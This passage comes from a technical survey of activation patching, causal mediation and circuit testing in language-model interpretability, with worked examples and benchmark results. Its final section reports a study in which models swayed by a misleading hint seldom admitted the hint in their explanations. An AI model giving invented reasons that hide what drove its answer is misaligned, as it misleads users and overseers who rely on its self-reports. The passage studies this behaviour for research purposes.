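The internal components of a neural network, such as attention heads, are also mediators, because the input determines their values and those values help determine the output. Direct and indirect effects have the same definitions here as in the exercise programme, but researchers cannot use the mediation formula to estimate them from a network's ordinary runs, so they overwrite a component's value and observe how the output changes.

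### Why adjustment gives way to experiment

Let $X = 1$ for one prompt and $X = 0$ for another, and let $M(x)$ be the value of an attention head on each. To calculate $Y(1, M(0))$, the mediation formula needs runs on the first prompt in which the head has the value it takes on the second. No such runs exist. Once we fix a network's random choices, the input determines every activation:

$$P(M = m \mid X = x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m = M(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

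Positivity therefore fails unless the head has the same value on both prompts, in which case the head has no indirect effect to measure. Across many different prompts, the head's value varies, but so does everything else the network computes from them. The prompt is a confounder, and adjusting for it removes all the variation in the head's value.

Suppose an early component $E$ is 1 when a prompt mentions a woman and 0 when it mentions a man. A later head copies $E$, and the network then writes "she" or "he". The last layer might read the head or read $E$ directly. Both versions produce the same activations and outputs on every prompt, so no analysis of those data can tell them apart. If we set the head to 0 while $E$ stays at 1, the first version switches to "he" and the second still writes "she".

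Anyone with access to a network's weights can do this experiment. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, note that researchers can observe the same sentence under any intervention, so they do not have to assume cross-world independence. An early layer may be a recanting witness, influencing both the head and the output, but researchers can still compute the nested counterfactual because two runs supply both values it needs.

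### Activation patching in two directions

Activation patching starts from a clean prompt, on which the network shows the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant property. A clean prompt might be "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", which the network should complete with "Anna". In the corrupted version, three different names take the places of Anna, Tom and the second Tom, so no name occurs twice. A common measure of the output is the logit difference, which is the network's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. With $X = 1$ for the clean prompt, the procedure is:

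1. Run the network on the clean prompt and save the output $Y(1)$ and the component's value $M(1)$.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save $Y(0)$ and $M(0)$.
3. To restore the component, run the corrupted prompt again, but replace $M(0)$ with $M(1)$ when the computation reaches it. The later layers continue from there and produce $Y(0, M(1))$.
4. To corrupt the component, run the clean prompt again and replace $M(1)$ with $M(0)$. The output is $Y(1, M(0))$.

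| Direction | Usual name | Calculation | Estimand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a clean value in a corrupted run | denoising | $Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0)$ | pure indirect effect |
| Corrupting a value in a clean run | noising | $Y(1) - Y(1, M(0))$ | total indirect effect |

The same four outputs also give both direct effects. The small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, so testing each head in both directions takes 290 runs for every pair of prompts.

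The two directions can give opposite answers. Suppose an output depends on two heads, each 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. The output also goes from 0 to 1, whether it is the maximum of the two heads or their product.

| Effect of one head | Output is the maximum | Output is the product |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring it | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupting it | 0 | 1 |

The first network outputs the maximum of its two heads, so either head is enough to produce the full output. If both are corrupted, restoring one recovers the whole output, and corrupting only one changes nothing because the other is still 1. The second network outputs the product, which needs both heads, so restoring only one has no effect and corrupting only one removes the output. A researcher who only corrupted heads one at a time would conclude that neither head matters in the first network, and one who only restored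 them one at a time would conclude the same about the second.

### The first studies: gender bias and grammar

Vig and colleagues introduced this use of mediation analysis in a study of gender bias. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by that of "she", for a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1, an increase of about 93 times its original value. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it had in the run with "man".

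They repeated this with 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, which made 2,873 prompts. The average total effect in GPT-2 small was a relative increase of 112. In a network of the same size with random weights it was 0.12, so the bias came from training. Patching about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of patching them all.

To test attention heads, they used longer sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They changed "she" to "he" and compared the probabilities of the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". Patching 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them. The first six heads their search selected were in layers 4 and 5.

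Vig and colleagues also compared the sum of the separate indirect effects with the effect of patching all the components at once. For attention heads, the two differed by at most 11.3%. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce one another, but part of the gap may come from measuring effects as ratios. If 100 neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.05, their separate effects sum to 5 and their joint effect is about 130, even though the effects are additive on a logarithmic scale.

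Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the same method to grammar. They switched the subject of a sentence between singular and plural and measured how much each neuron contributed to the choice of verb form. They used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. GPT-2 appeared to have two mechanisms for agreement, one of which was active only when the subject and verb were adjacent. Sentences with similar structures relied on similar sets of neurons. Attention heads gave no consistent results.

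### The interaction between a component and the rest of the network

Both studies restored values, so they measured pure indirect effects, whereas *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) uses total indirect effects. The choice would matter only if the two differed, and Vig and colleagues found them close for attention heads. A line fitted to the two effects had a slope of 1.04, with an $R^2$ of 0.78.

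Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, showed that they can differ a great deal. The difference is the interaction:

$$\text{INT} = Y(1) - Y(0, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0)$$

$$\text{total indirect effect} = \text{pure indirect effect} + \text{INT}$$

It is the same quantity as the 0.18 in the exercise example. For one head in the toy networks, it is −1 with the maximum and +1 with the product.

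The design of transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most other language models, makes such interactions hard to avoid. For each word, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer $\ell$ adds its results to it:

$$z_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \sum_i h_\ell^i(x_{\ell-1}), \qquad x_\ell = z_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(z_\ell)$$

Here $x_{\ell-1}$ is the stream that enters the layer, $h_\ell^i$ is the output of attention head $i$, and the MLP is a small network that processes each word separately. Patching one head changes one term in the first sum. The remaining terms bypass the head and still carry information from the unpatched prompt. Later layers receive only the total and process it non-linearly, so the effect of changing the head depends on what those other terms contain.

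Suppose the later layers square the sum of the head and its bypass, each of which is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. The output is then 0 on the corrupted prompt and $(1+1)^2 = 4$ on the clean one. Restoring the head on the corrupted prompt raises the output from 0 to 1, so the pure indirect effect is 1. Corrupting the head on the clean prompt lowers the output from 4 to 1, so the total indirect effect is 3. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, which is 2.

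For any smooth function of the residual stream, Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in its bypass, and $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs. In the example this is $1 \times 2 \times 1 = 2$. Every component has a bypass, but the interaction is small if the two prompts produce similar activations or if the later layers are nearly linear between them. It is zero if the effects of the component and the bypass simply add up.

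The choice of prompts therefore affects the result. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of several models by both indirect effects and measured how well the rankings agreed:

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object identification | names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
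| Indirect object identification | all names replaced, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object identification | all names replaced, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

The task with Anna and Tom is called indirect object identification. The correlation was also low when the network had to complete a range of years with a later year. It was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in the largest GPT-2.

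According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, Vig's group saw little interaction because replacing "she" with "he" barely changes a prompt. Even so, the two rankings of heads on that group's gender-bias task had a correlation of only 0.603. Most heads have effects near zero, so small differences may reorder them.

Some standard test cases for interpretability methods would not reveal the problem, so a method could do well on them and still miss important heads in a trained language model. Researchers use a tool called Tracr to turn short programs into transformers with known mechanisms, then check whether a method finds the right components. In 99 of 129 such networks, the interaction was practically zero for every component and pair of prompts. Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so most effects are additive.

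### Backup heads

In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification. "Name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. Other heads detect that a name has occurred before, and "S-inhibition" heads then steer the name movers away from the repeated name. When the researchers disabled the name movers, "backup" heads copied the right name instead. They found the backups by disabling whole groups of heads, because disabling one head at a time had not revealed them.

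Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with all the names replaced in the corrupted version. The table lists six of the 26 heads and their effects on the logit difference. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect (restoring) | Interaction | Total indirect effect (corrupting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
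| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H10 | backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| L5H5 | detects repeated names | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L7H9 | S-inhibition | 0.197 | 0.794 | 0.991 |
| L10H7 | promotes the wrong name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Of all 144 heads, L9H9 has the largest effect when restored but only the 12th largest when corrupted. Corrupting L9H6 even improves the answer. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by the pure effect and between 15th and 128th by the total effect. These heads resemble the maximum in the toy example because the network still mostly works without any one of them.

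The nine heads that help to detect repeated names resemble the product. All nine rank in the top 26 by the total effect, but only L5H5 does by the pure effect. This is because the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, so if researchers restore only one of these heads, the others on which it depends still have nothing to detect. Studies often call the highest-ranking heads the circuit, so using only one of the two directions would leave out either backup heads or most of the heads that recognise the repeated name.

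It is tempting to read a negative interaction as proof that a head backs up the name movers, but the interaction describes a head's relation to the whole rest of the network. To test a particular relation, Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted two groups of heads, $A$ and $B$, together:

$$\text{effect of corrupting both} = \text{effect of } A + \text{effect of } B + \text{xINT}(A, B)$$

A positive cross-interaction (xINT) means that each group matters more when the other is corrupted, as expected of backups. For L10H10 and two other backup heads with negative interactions, the cross-interaction with the name movers had a magnitude of at most 0.02. L10H2 had an interaction of only −0.07, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were corrupted too. L11H2 switched from hurting the answer to helping it. Measuring heads one at a time would not have shown which ones back up the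 name movers.

Cross-interactions also matter for modules. Corrupting the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and corrupting the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Corrupting all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, less than corrupting the circuit alone. The 118 heads outside the circuit help the network when the circuit is working but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted. In the task with years, corrupting the MLP in layer 1 lowered the output measure by 0.374, and corrupting the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Corrupting both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate effects.

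A module of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so measuring every interaction is infeasible for larger circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend treating the interaction as information about the network rather than an error to remove. Patching in both directions provides some of this information and takes only about twice as many runs. A large gap between the results shows that a head's importance depends on the rest of the network. To find out which other heads are responsible, researchers have to test groups of heads, and they still need a hypothesis about what each group does.

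### Which component should be the mediator?

Attention heads are only one choice. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, compared the kinds of mediator that researchers use:

| Mediator | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | There are few of them to test | It carries many kinds of information at once |
| Neuron | It is small and easy to list | It often responds to several unrelated things |
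| Attention head | It moves information between words and is easy to list | It usually has several roles, and other heads may compensate for it |
| Direction | It can represent one concept spread over many neurons | There are infinitely many, so researchers have to learn it from data |
| Learned feature | It is often easy to interpret, and finding it needs no prior hypothesis | It captures the activations imperfectly, and someone has to label it |

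A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. To patch it, we change the activations only along that combination. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction, $h_1$ holds the clean activations and $h_0$ the corrupted ones, the restored activations are

$$h = h_0 + (v \cdot h_1 - v \cdot h_0)\,v$$

Suppose two neurons have the values $(0, 1)$ on the corrupted prompt and $(4, 3)$ on the clean one, and the concept is their sum. Restoring only the first neuron gives $(4, 1)$, which has a sum of 5. Restoring the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(3, 4)$, which has the clean sum of 7 and keeps the difference between the neurons from the corrupted prompt.

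Researchers can find a direction by training a classifier to predict a concept from the activations. Mueller and colleagues warn that this produces many false positives, because a network may contain information that it doesn't use. Sparse autoencoders learn features without labels, but they also rely on patterns in the activations. With either method, researchers still have to patch the direction or feature to learn whether it affects the output. Some concepts may not fit a single direction. For example, language models can represent the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions.

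Less of the effect bypasses a larger mediator, but a larger mediator also locates the behaviour less precisely. In the extreme case, the mediator is the whole residual stream after some layer, at every word. Nothing bypasses it, so restoring it reproduces the clean output exactly, and there is no interaction. But the result is the same for every layer, so it doesn't show where in the network the behaviour arises. Vig and colleagues note that patching all neurons at once likewise reproduces the total effect by definition.

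Mueller and colleagues recommend choosing the mediator according to the purpose of the study. Heads, neurons or layers are enough to find roughly where a behaviour arises. Learned features are a good starting point for explaining a behaviour without a prior hypothesis. To test a specific hypothesis, researchers can search for the set of directions that would play the role of a particular variable. Patching takes at least one run per candidate, which adds up to a lot of computation in large models. Faster methods estimate all the effects from gradients, but these estimates are not always accurate, so it makes sense to patch the most promising candidates afterwards.

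Identifying a mediator is not enough to determine how best to change the model's behaviour. Dobriban observes that rigorous methods for intervening on identified mediators do not yet exist.

### Networks built to satisfy the assumptions

Instead of searching a finished network for suitable mediators, researchers can build them in. Mueller and colleagues suggest training networks whose neurons each represent one understandable feature, although this would probably require larger networks or accept worse performance. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, add a new final stage to an existing network. It first converts the network's activations $Z$ into a set of concepts $M$ that people have labelled, such as "climb" or "left turn", and then calculates the output from the concepts alone:

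$$X \rightarrow Z \rightarrow M \rightarrow \hat{Y}$$

The input affects the output only through the concepts, so its direct effect is zero. Once the concepts are fixed, the output can vary only because of random noise in the last step. That noise is independent of everything before it, so nothing can confound the relationship between the concepts and the output.

This structure doesn't guarantee positivity. To estimate what would happen if "climb" were absent, the method needs a plausible value for the concept under the opposite label. The network never produces that value for the same input, so a separate model trained on inputs with the opposite label generates it. If no similar input has that label, the generated value is an extrapolation.

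Rountree and colleagues also train the network to meet three requirements. Changing a concept that is absent should not affect the output, the concepts that are present should be enough to produce the right output, and the effects of separate concepts should add up. The last requirement pushes interactions towards zero. They then measured how much of the effect on the output passed through concepts that were present:

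| Task | With the three requirements | Same network without them | Earlier concept-based network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling a simulated aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Driving a simulated car | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Identifying bird species | not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% |

In the aircraft task, two of the four concepts are present at any time, and in the driving task, one of three is. So the earlier network's results are about what we would expect if every concept had the same influence, whether present or not, even though the network predicted the concepts with at least 90% accuracy. Most of the improvement comes from the architecture, in which an absent concept has a value near zero and contributes almost nothing to the output.

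In the driving task, the new network's error in imitating the original driver was 0.0419, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier network, although both could complete the track. The method also depends heavily on correct labels. When Rountree and colleagues introduced errors into 10% of the aircraft labels in a separate set of runs, the share of the effect that passed through the right concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6%. The accuracy of the predicted concepts barely changed, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the drop.

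## How have experiments confirmed or refuted hypotheses taken from explanations?

An explanation of a model becomes a testable hypothesis once it predicts the result of an intervention. Researchers have tested several kinds of explanation this way, from gradient scores for single attention heads to a language model's own account of its reasons. Many predictions held, but stricter controls removed the apparent support for some others.

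### Designing a test

Suppose an attribution method gives high scores to three of GPT-2's attention heads on the prompt about Anna and Tom, and a researcher concludes that these heads copy the right name to the output. A good test of this explanation predicts the direction and size of an effect, such as that replacing the three heads' activations with those from the corrupted prompt will lower the logit difference by at least 2. Predicting only that the three heads matter is too vague to test, because changing almost any component changes the output a little.

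The intervention has to fit the claim. Corrupting the heads tests whether they are necessary for the behavior, while restoring them tests whether they are sufficient. The choice of corrupted prompt also affects what the experiment tests. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that if this prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the network chooses between the right name and a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

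The outcome measure must be sensitive enough to detect the predicted effect. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) measured the effects of small interventions on language models, using both next-word probabilities and the text the models wrote. For one model, 1,126 of 1,164 measurements on the text were exactly zero. The text changes only when an intervention makes a different word the most likely one, so those zeros do not show that the interventions had no effect.

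A control shows how much of the effect any similar intervention would have produced. For the three heads, the researcher can corrupt many random sets of three heads from the same layers. If corrupting those sets lowers the logit difference by 1.8 on average, a fall of 2 from corrupting the original three is little evidence that they copy names. Eftekharizadeh recommends a control that goes through the same procedure as the real intervention but lacks the information under study. The evidence is the difference between the two effects. The researcher also has to check that both interventions changed the network's activations by similar amounts.

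The test needs new inputs, because a researcher who tries many components on the same prompts will find some that look important by chance. Eftekharizadeh split the questions into three parts: one for developing the methods, one for choosing the remaining settings, and one for a single final test. In one model, an intervention had an effect of 0.0018 on the second part, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The effect on the third part was −0.0006, and the interval included zero.

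The researcher should also decide beforehand what would count against the hypothesis. In the example, the hypothesis could fail if the logit difference falls by less than 2, or if the random sets produce at least half as large a fall. Failure would count against the claim about these three heads on this task, but it would not show that GPT-2 has no heads that copy names.

### Confidence limits for an average effect

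Tests on a limited number of prompts leave some uncertainty about the average effect. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes a way to put limits on it. The researcher first specifies which inputs and interventions the average covers, and a score between 0 and 1 for each test. For activation patching, the score can be the share of the clean behaviour that a patch recovers:

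$$\text{recovery} = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $g$ is the logit difference, and recovery is clipped to between 0 and 1. If $g$ is 4 on the clean prompt, 0 on the corrupted prompt and 3 after patching, the recovery is 0.75.

Suppose the hypothesis is that restoring a module recovers at least 0.75 on average, and 200 fresh pairs of prompts give an average of 0.80. For $n$ independent tests and a permitted error probability $\delta$, Hoeffding's inequality gives the limits

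$$\hat\theta \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the observed average. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 200$, they are $0.80 \pm 0.096$, or about 0.70 to 0.90. The true average could be below 0.75, so the result does not confirm the hypothesis. To narrow the limits to $\pm 0.05$, the researcher needs 738 pairs. An average of 0.81 on those pairs would give limits of 0.76 and 0.86 and confirm the hypothesis.

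These limits are valid only if the researcher fixed the number of pairs in advance. Somebody who checks after every hundred pairs and stops as soon as the lower limit passes 0.75 has many chances to be lucky. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which hold at every sample size simultaneously. A simple version divides the permitted error among all possible checks:

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

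These values add up to $\delta$ over all $n$. After 738 pairs, the limits are $\pm 0.109$ instead of $\pm 0.05$, so an average of 0.81 is no longer enough to confirm the hypothesis. At that average, the researcher would need about 2,800 pairs, but could look at the results as often as they liked.

Testing many components and reporting the best one also makes the reported result more likely to be due to chance. A simple correction is to divide $\delta$ by the number of components tested. For GPT-2's 144 heads, this widens the fixed limits for 738 pairs from $\pm 0.05$ to $\pm 0.077$.

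Researchers may also want to run more tests on interventions that have already failed. Suppose a claim covers ten components equally, and patching gives a score of 1 for nine of them and 0 for the tenth, so the true average is 0.9. If a researcher devotes 30% of the tests to the tenth component and divides the rest equally among all ten, the plain average falls to 0.63. Asiaee corrects this by weighting each test by its intended probability divided by its actual probability. The tenth component gets a weight of $0.1/0.37$ and each of the others gets $0.1/0.07$, which brings the average back to 0.9. It makes sense to report the tenth component's score separately, because the average doesn't show that the claim is entirely false for that component.

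Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which scores vary as much as they can. Asiaee's other type of confidence sequence adapts to the variation in the data and is often much narrower. Asiaee tested both types on GPT-2 small by restoring circuits of 3 to 13 heads on the task with Anna and Tom. The average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972. After 2,000 tests, the limits were about $\pm 0.070$ with the Hoeffding method and $\pm 0.005$ with the adaptive one. The adaptive method needed 102 tests to confirm that the largest circuit recovers at least 0.90, compared with 1,875 for the Hoeffding method.

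The three-head circuit recovered 0.964, nearly as much as the largest circuit. The other ten heads may still matter, because Asiaee only restored heads, and the heads that detect repeated names matter mainly when they are corrupted.

A confirmed average applies only to the interventions the researcher specified. Asiaee also reduced a layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256 and tested whether the smaller network still behaved like the original. Each test replaced some units' values in both networks with their values on another image, then checked whether the two networks' predictions agreed. They agreed in 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Reporting only the first result would greatly overstate how well the smaller network explains the original.

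### Attribution patching and exact patching

Activation patching takes a separate run for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens in the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron values to patch. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one calculation of gradients. If $M(1)$ and $M(0)$ are a component's values on the clean and corrupted prompts, the estimated change in the output $Y$ from corrupting the component is

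$$\bigl(M(0) - M(1)\bigr)^\top \left.\frac{\partial Y}{\partial M}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

Each score is the change in the component times the slope of the output on the clean prompt. It is exact if the rest of the network responds linearly. The score also predicts the effect of patching the component, so researchers can check it by running that experiment.

The estimate can fail when the slope changes between the clean and corrupted activations. In the earlier example, where the output is the square of the sum of a head and its bypass, corrupting the head changes the output by −3 and restoring it changes the output by 1. Attribution patching predicts −4 and 0, because the slope is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

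Kramár and colleagues identified two common ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One involves attention weights, which determine how much a head takes from each word. These weights lie between 0 and 1, and near either end they hardly respond to small changes in the scores they are calculated from. In the simplest case, a weight is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the score. If $s$ is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The slope at $s = 6$ is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.02. Kramár and colleagues fix this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

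The other problem arises when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If they are 1.00 and −0.90, the total is 0.10. A 10% error in the indirect effect changes it to −0.99 and the total to 0.01, so a moderately important component looks negligible. The improved method makes such cancellations less likely by repeating the estimate with the gradient blocked through a different layer each time, then averaging the absolute values of the results.

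In tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than the other methods Kramár and colleagues tried, and their improvements to it helped further. They recommend checking the highest-scoring components with exact patching, which exposes overestimated scores but can't find important components that scored too low. To estimate how large a missed effect could be, they also patch random groups of the remaining components and compare groups with and without a given component.

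Zhang and Wang (2026) later measured these errors in *When Attribution Patching Lies* by comparing the estimates with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the full range of effects. They also tested a correction that adds half the second derivative times the square of the change. In the squared example, this adds 1 to the estimate of −4, giving the correct −3. For large changes, they divided the path between the two values into steps and corrected each step separately.

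| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well in the first two rows. In the third, the change is too large for a single step, which makes the estimate worse. On factual recall, the error remains above half of the range even after five steps, so these estimates cannot replace exact patching.

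Rankings can be reliable even when the estimated effect sizes are wrong. On the task with Anna and Tom, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 most important heads in GPT-2. But it ranked one head that detects repeated names 27th, while exact patching ranked it 7th, so a researcher who checked only attribution patching's top 20 would have missed it.

A few exact measurements can also improve the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. They patched a small sample of components exactly, took the median error, and corrected all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. In Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time was spent checking more of the largest estimates.

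The sample has to represent the components it is used to correct. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the average error increased in eight of nine settings. They also reused each component's errors from earlier prompts, which reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall but raised it by 52% for one model on the task with Anna and Tom.

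### Testing whole circuits

Good estimates for single components don't guarantee a good circuit, because the components' effects can interact. To test a circuit, MIB keeps its connections intact and gives everything else in the network the values from a corrupted prompt. If $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full network and $\varnothing$ the network with every connection corrupted, the circuit's faithfulness is

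$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A value of 1 means the circuit behaves like the full network on this measure. The benchmark calculates $f$ for circuits of many sizes and averages its distance from 1, so lower numbers in the table are better. Random circuits serve as the control. The last column covers difficult school science questions.

| Method for choosing connections | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Llama-3.1, science |
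|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | not tested |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Attribution patching clearly beat random choice in all three columns. In many other cases, its circuits came close to the full network's behaviour. A method that looks for similar activations without intervening did worse, and on the task with Anna and Tom it was worse than random choice for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

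Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues also trained a network with a known circuit, and exact patching ranked its true connections worse than chance. They suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow, and that patching connections one at a time may miss interactions between them.

The version with integrated gradients did best on average. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that this version uses the corrupted input as its baseline. In the squared example, the head and its bypass both rise from 0 to 1 along the path from that baseline, so the average slope and the head's score are both 2. This score is the average of the head's effect when restored (1) and its effect when corrupted (3). Such a score may help to choose a circuit, but it is not the result of either experiment.

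In a later competition on the same benchmark, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from averaging the scores of several methods. Another team removed connections whose scores were positive on some samples and negative on others. Its circuits equalled or beat earlier results on several tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching.

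Published circuits have also had mixed results in formal tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested whether each of six such circuits preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. The circuits that researchers had built into a model met these criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

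### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows a possible sequence of steps between a prompt and an answer. In *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025), researchers train a replacement for some of the model's parts that imitates their output using features that are easier to interpret. The graph then traces how these features influence one another and the answer on a single prompt. Since the replacement only approximates the original model, each step in the graph is a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test these hypotheses by suppressing the features in the original model or swapping them for others.

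In a companion study, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first identified Texas and then used it to reach "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

Swapping features is a stronger test here than suppressing them. Suppression could stop the model from answering "Austin" just by damaging it, but random damage is very unlikely to produce the capital of the state whose features the researchers inserted. The swap result therefore supports a specific claim about the features' role on this prompt.

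This success does not show how often attribution graphs are right. The researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from that quarter. The figure measures how often a graph was useful, not how often interventions confirmed its predictions. Neuronpedia has since presented replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

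### Explanations in terms of concepts

Some explanations concern concepts that are not inputs to the model, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food. In 2019, Yash Goyal and colleagues defined the causal concept effect (CaCE) of a concept $C$ on a model's output $f(X)$:

$$\text{CaCE} = E[f(X) \mid do(C = 1)] - E[f(X) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

Measuring a concept's causal effect on a model's output requires inputs that differ in the concept but are otherwise the same. Goyal and colleagues used generative models to approximate such pairs of images. CEBaB, a benchmark from 2022, has pairs of restaurant reviews in which people edited what the original said about the food, service, ambiance or noise. Researchers can test an explanation by comparing the change it predicts with the actual change in the model's output between the two reviews. If rewriting praise for the food as a complaint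 lowers the model's rating by 1.3, from 4.2 to 2.9, an explanation that predicted a fall of 0.5 is wrong by 0.8.

MIB applies a similar test to concepts inside a network. A researcher proposes a simple procedure that the network may follow and identifies the activations that may represent one of its variables. For addition, the variable could be whether a 1 is carried from the ones column to the tens. The researcher then runs the network on 17 + 25, which requires a carry, but replaces the proposed activations with their values from 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer 32 instead of 42.

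The hypothesis predicts a specific wrong answer, so the experiment can distinguish the effect of the proposed variable from that of general damage to the network. The score is the percentage of pairs on which the network gives the predicted answer. The table shows the best layer's score under three ways of selecting activations. The first trains directions to pass the test, and the other two select neurons or sparse autoencoder features.

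| Variable and model | Learned directions | Neurons | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to an easy science question, Gemma-2 | 94% | 99% | 89% |
| Answer to an easy science question, Llama-3.1 | 99% | 100% | 94% |
| Carried 1 in addition, Gemma-2 | 35% | 43% | 44% |
| Carried 1 in addition, Llama-3.1 | 65% | 58% | 55% |

The experiments support the claim that the networks represent the answer to a science question in the selected activations. They give much weaker support to the claim that the networks carry a 1 when they add, as people do. The low scores could mean that the networks add in some other way, or that none of the methods found the right activations.

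Sparse autoencoder features did not generally do better than neurons in this test, although they are supposed to be easier to interpret. An explanation can therefore have more readable parts without predicting interventions more accurately. Arad and colleagues report that one team in the later competition improved on the earlier results with methods that can select more complicated patterns of activations.

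### Models' explanations of their own answers

When a language model explains an answer, the explanation may be based on what led to the answer, or it may be a plausible reason invented afterwards. Eftekharizadeh tested this by adding a misleading hint to multiple-choice questions, saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The hint made three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters choose that option more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points, but their explanations attributed the answer to the hint in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

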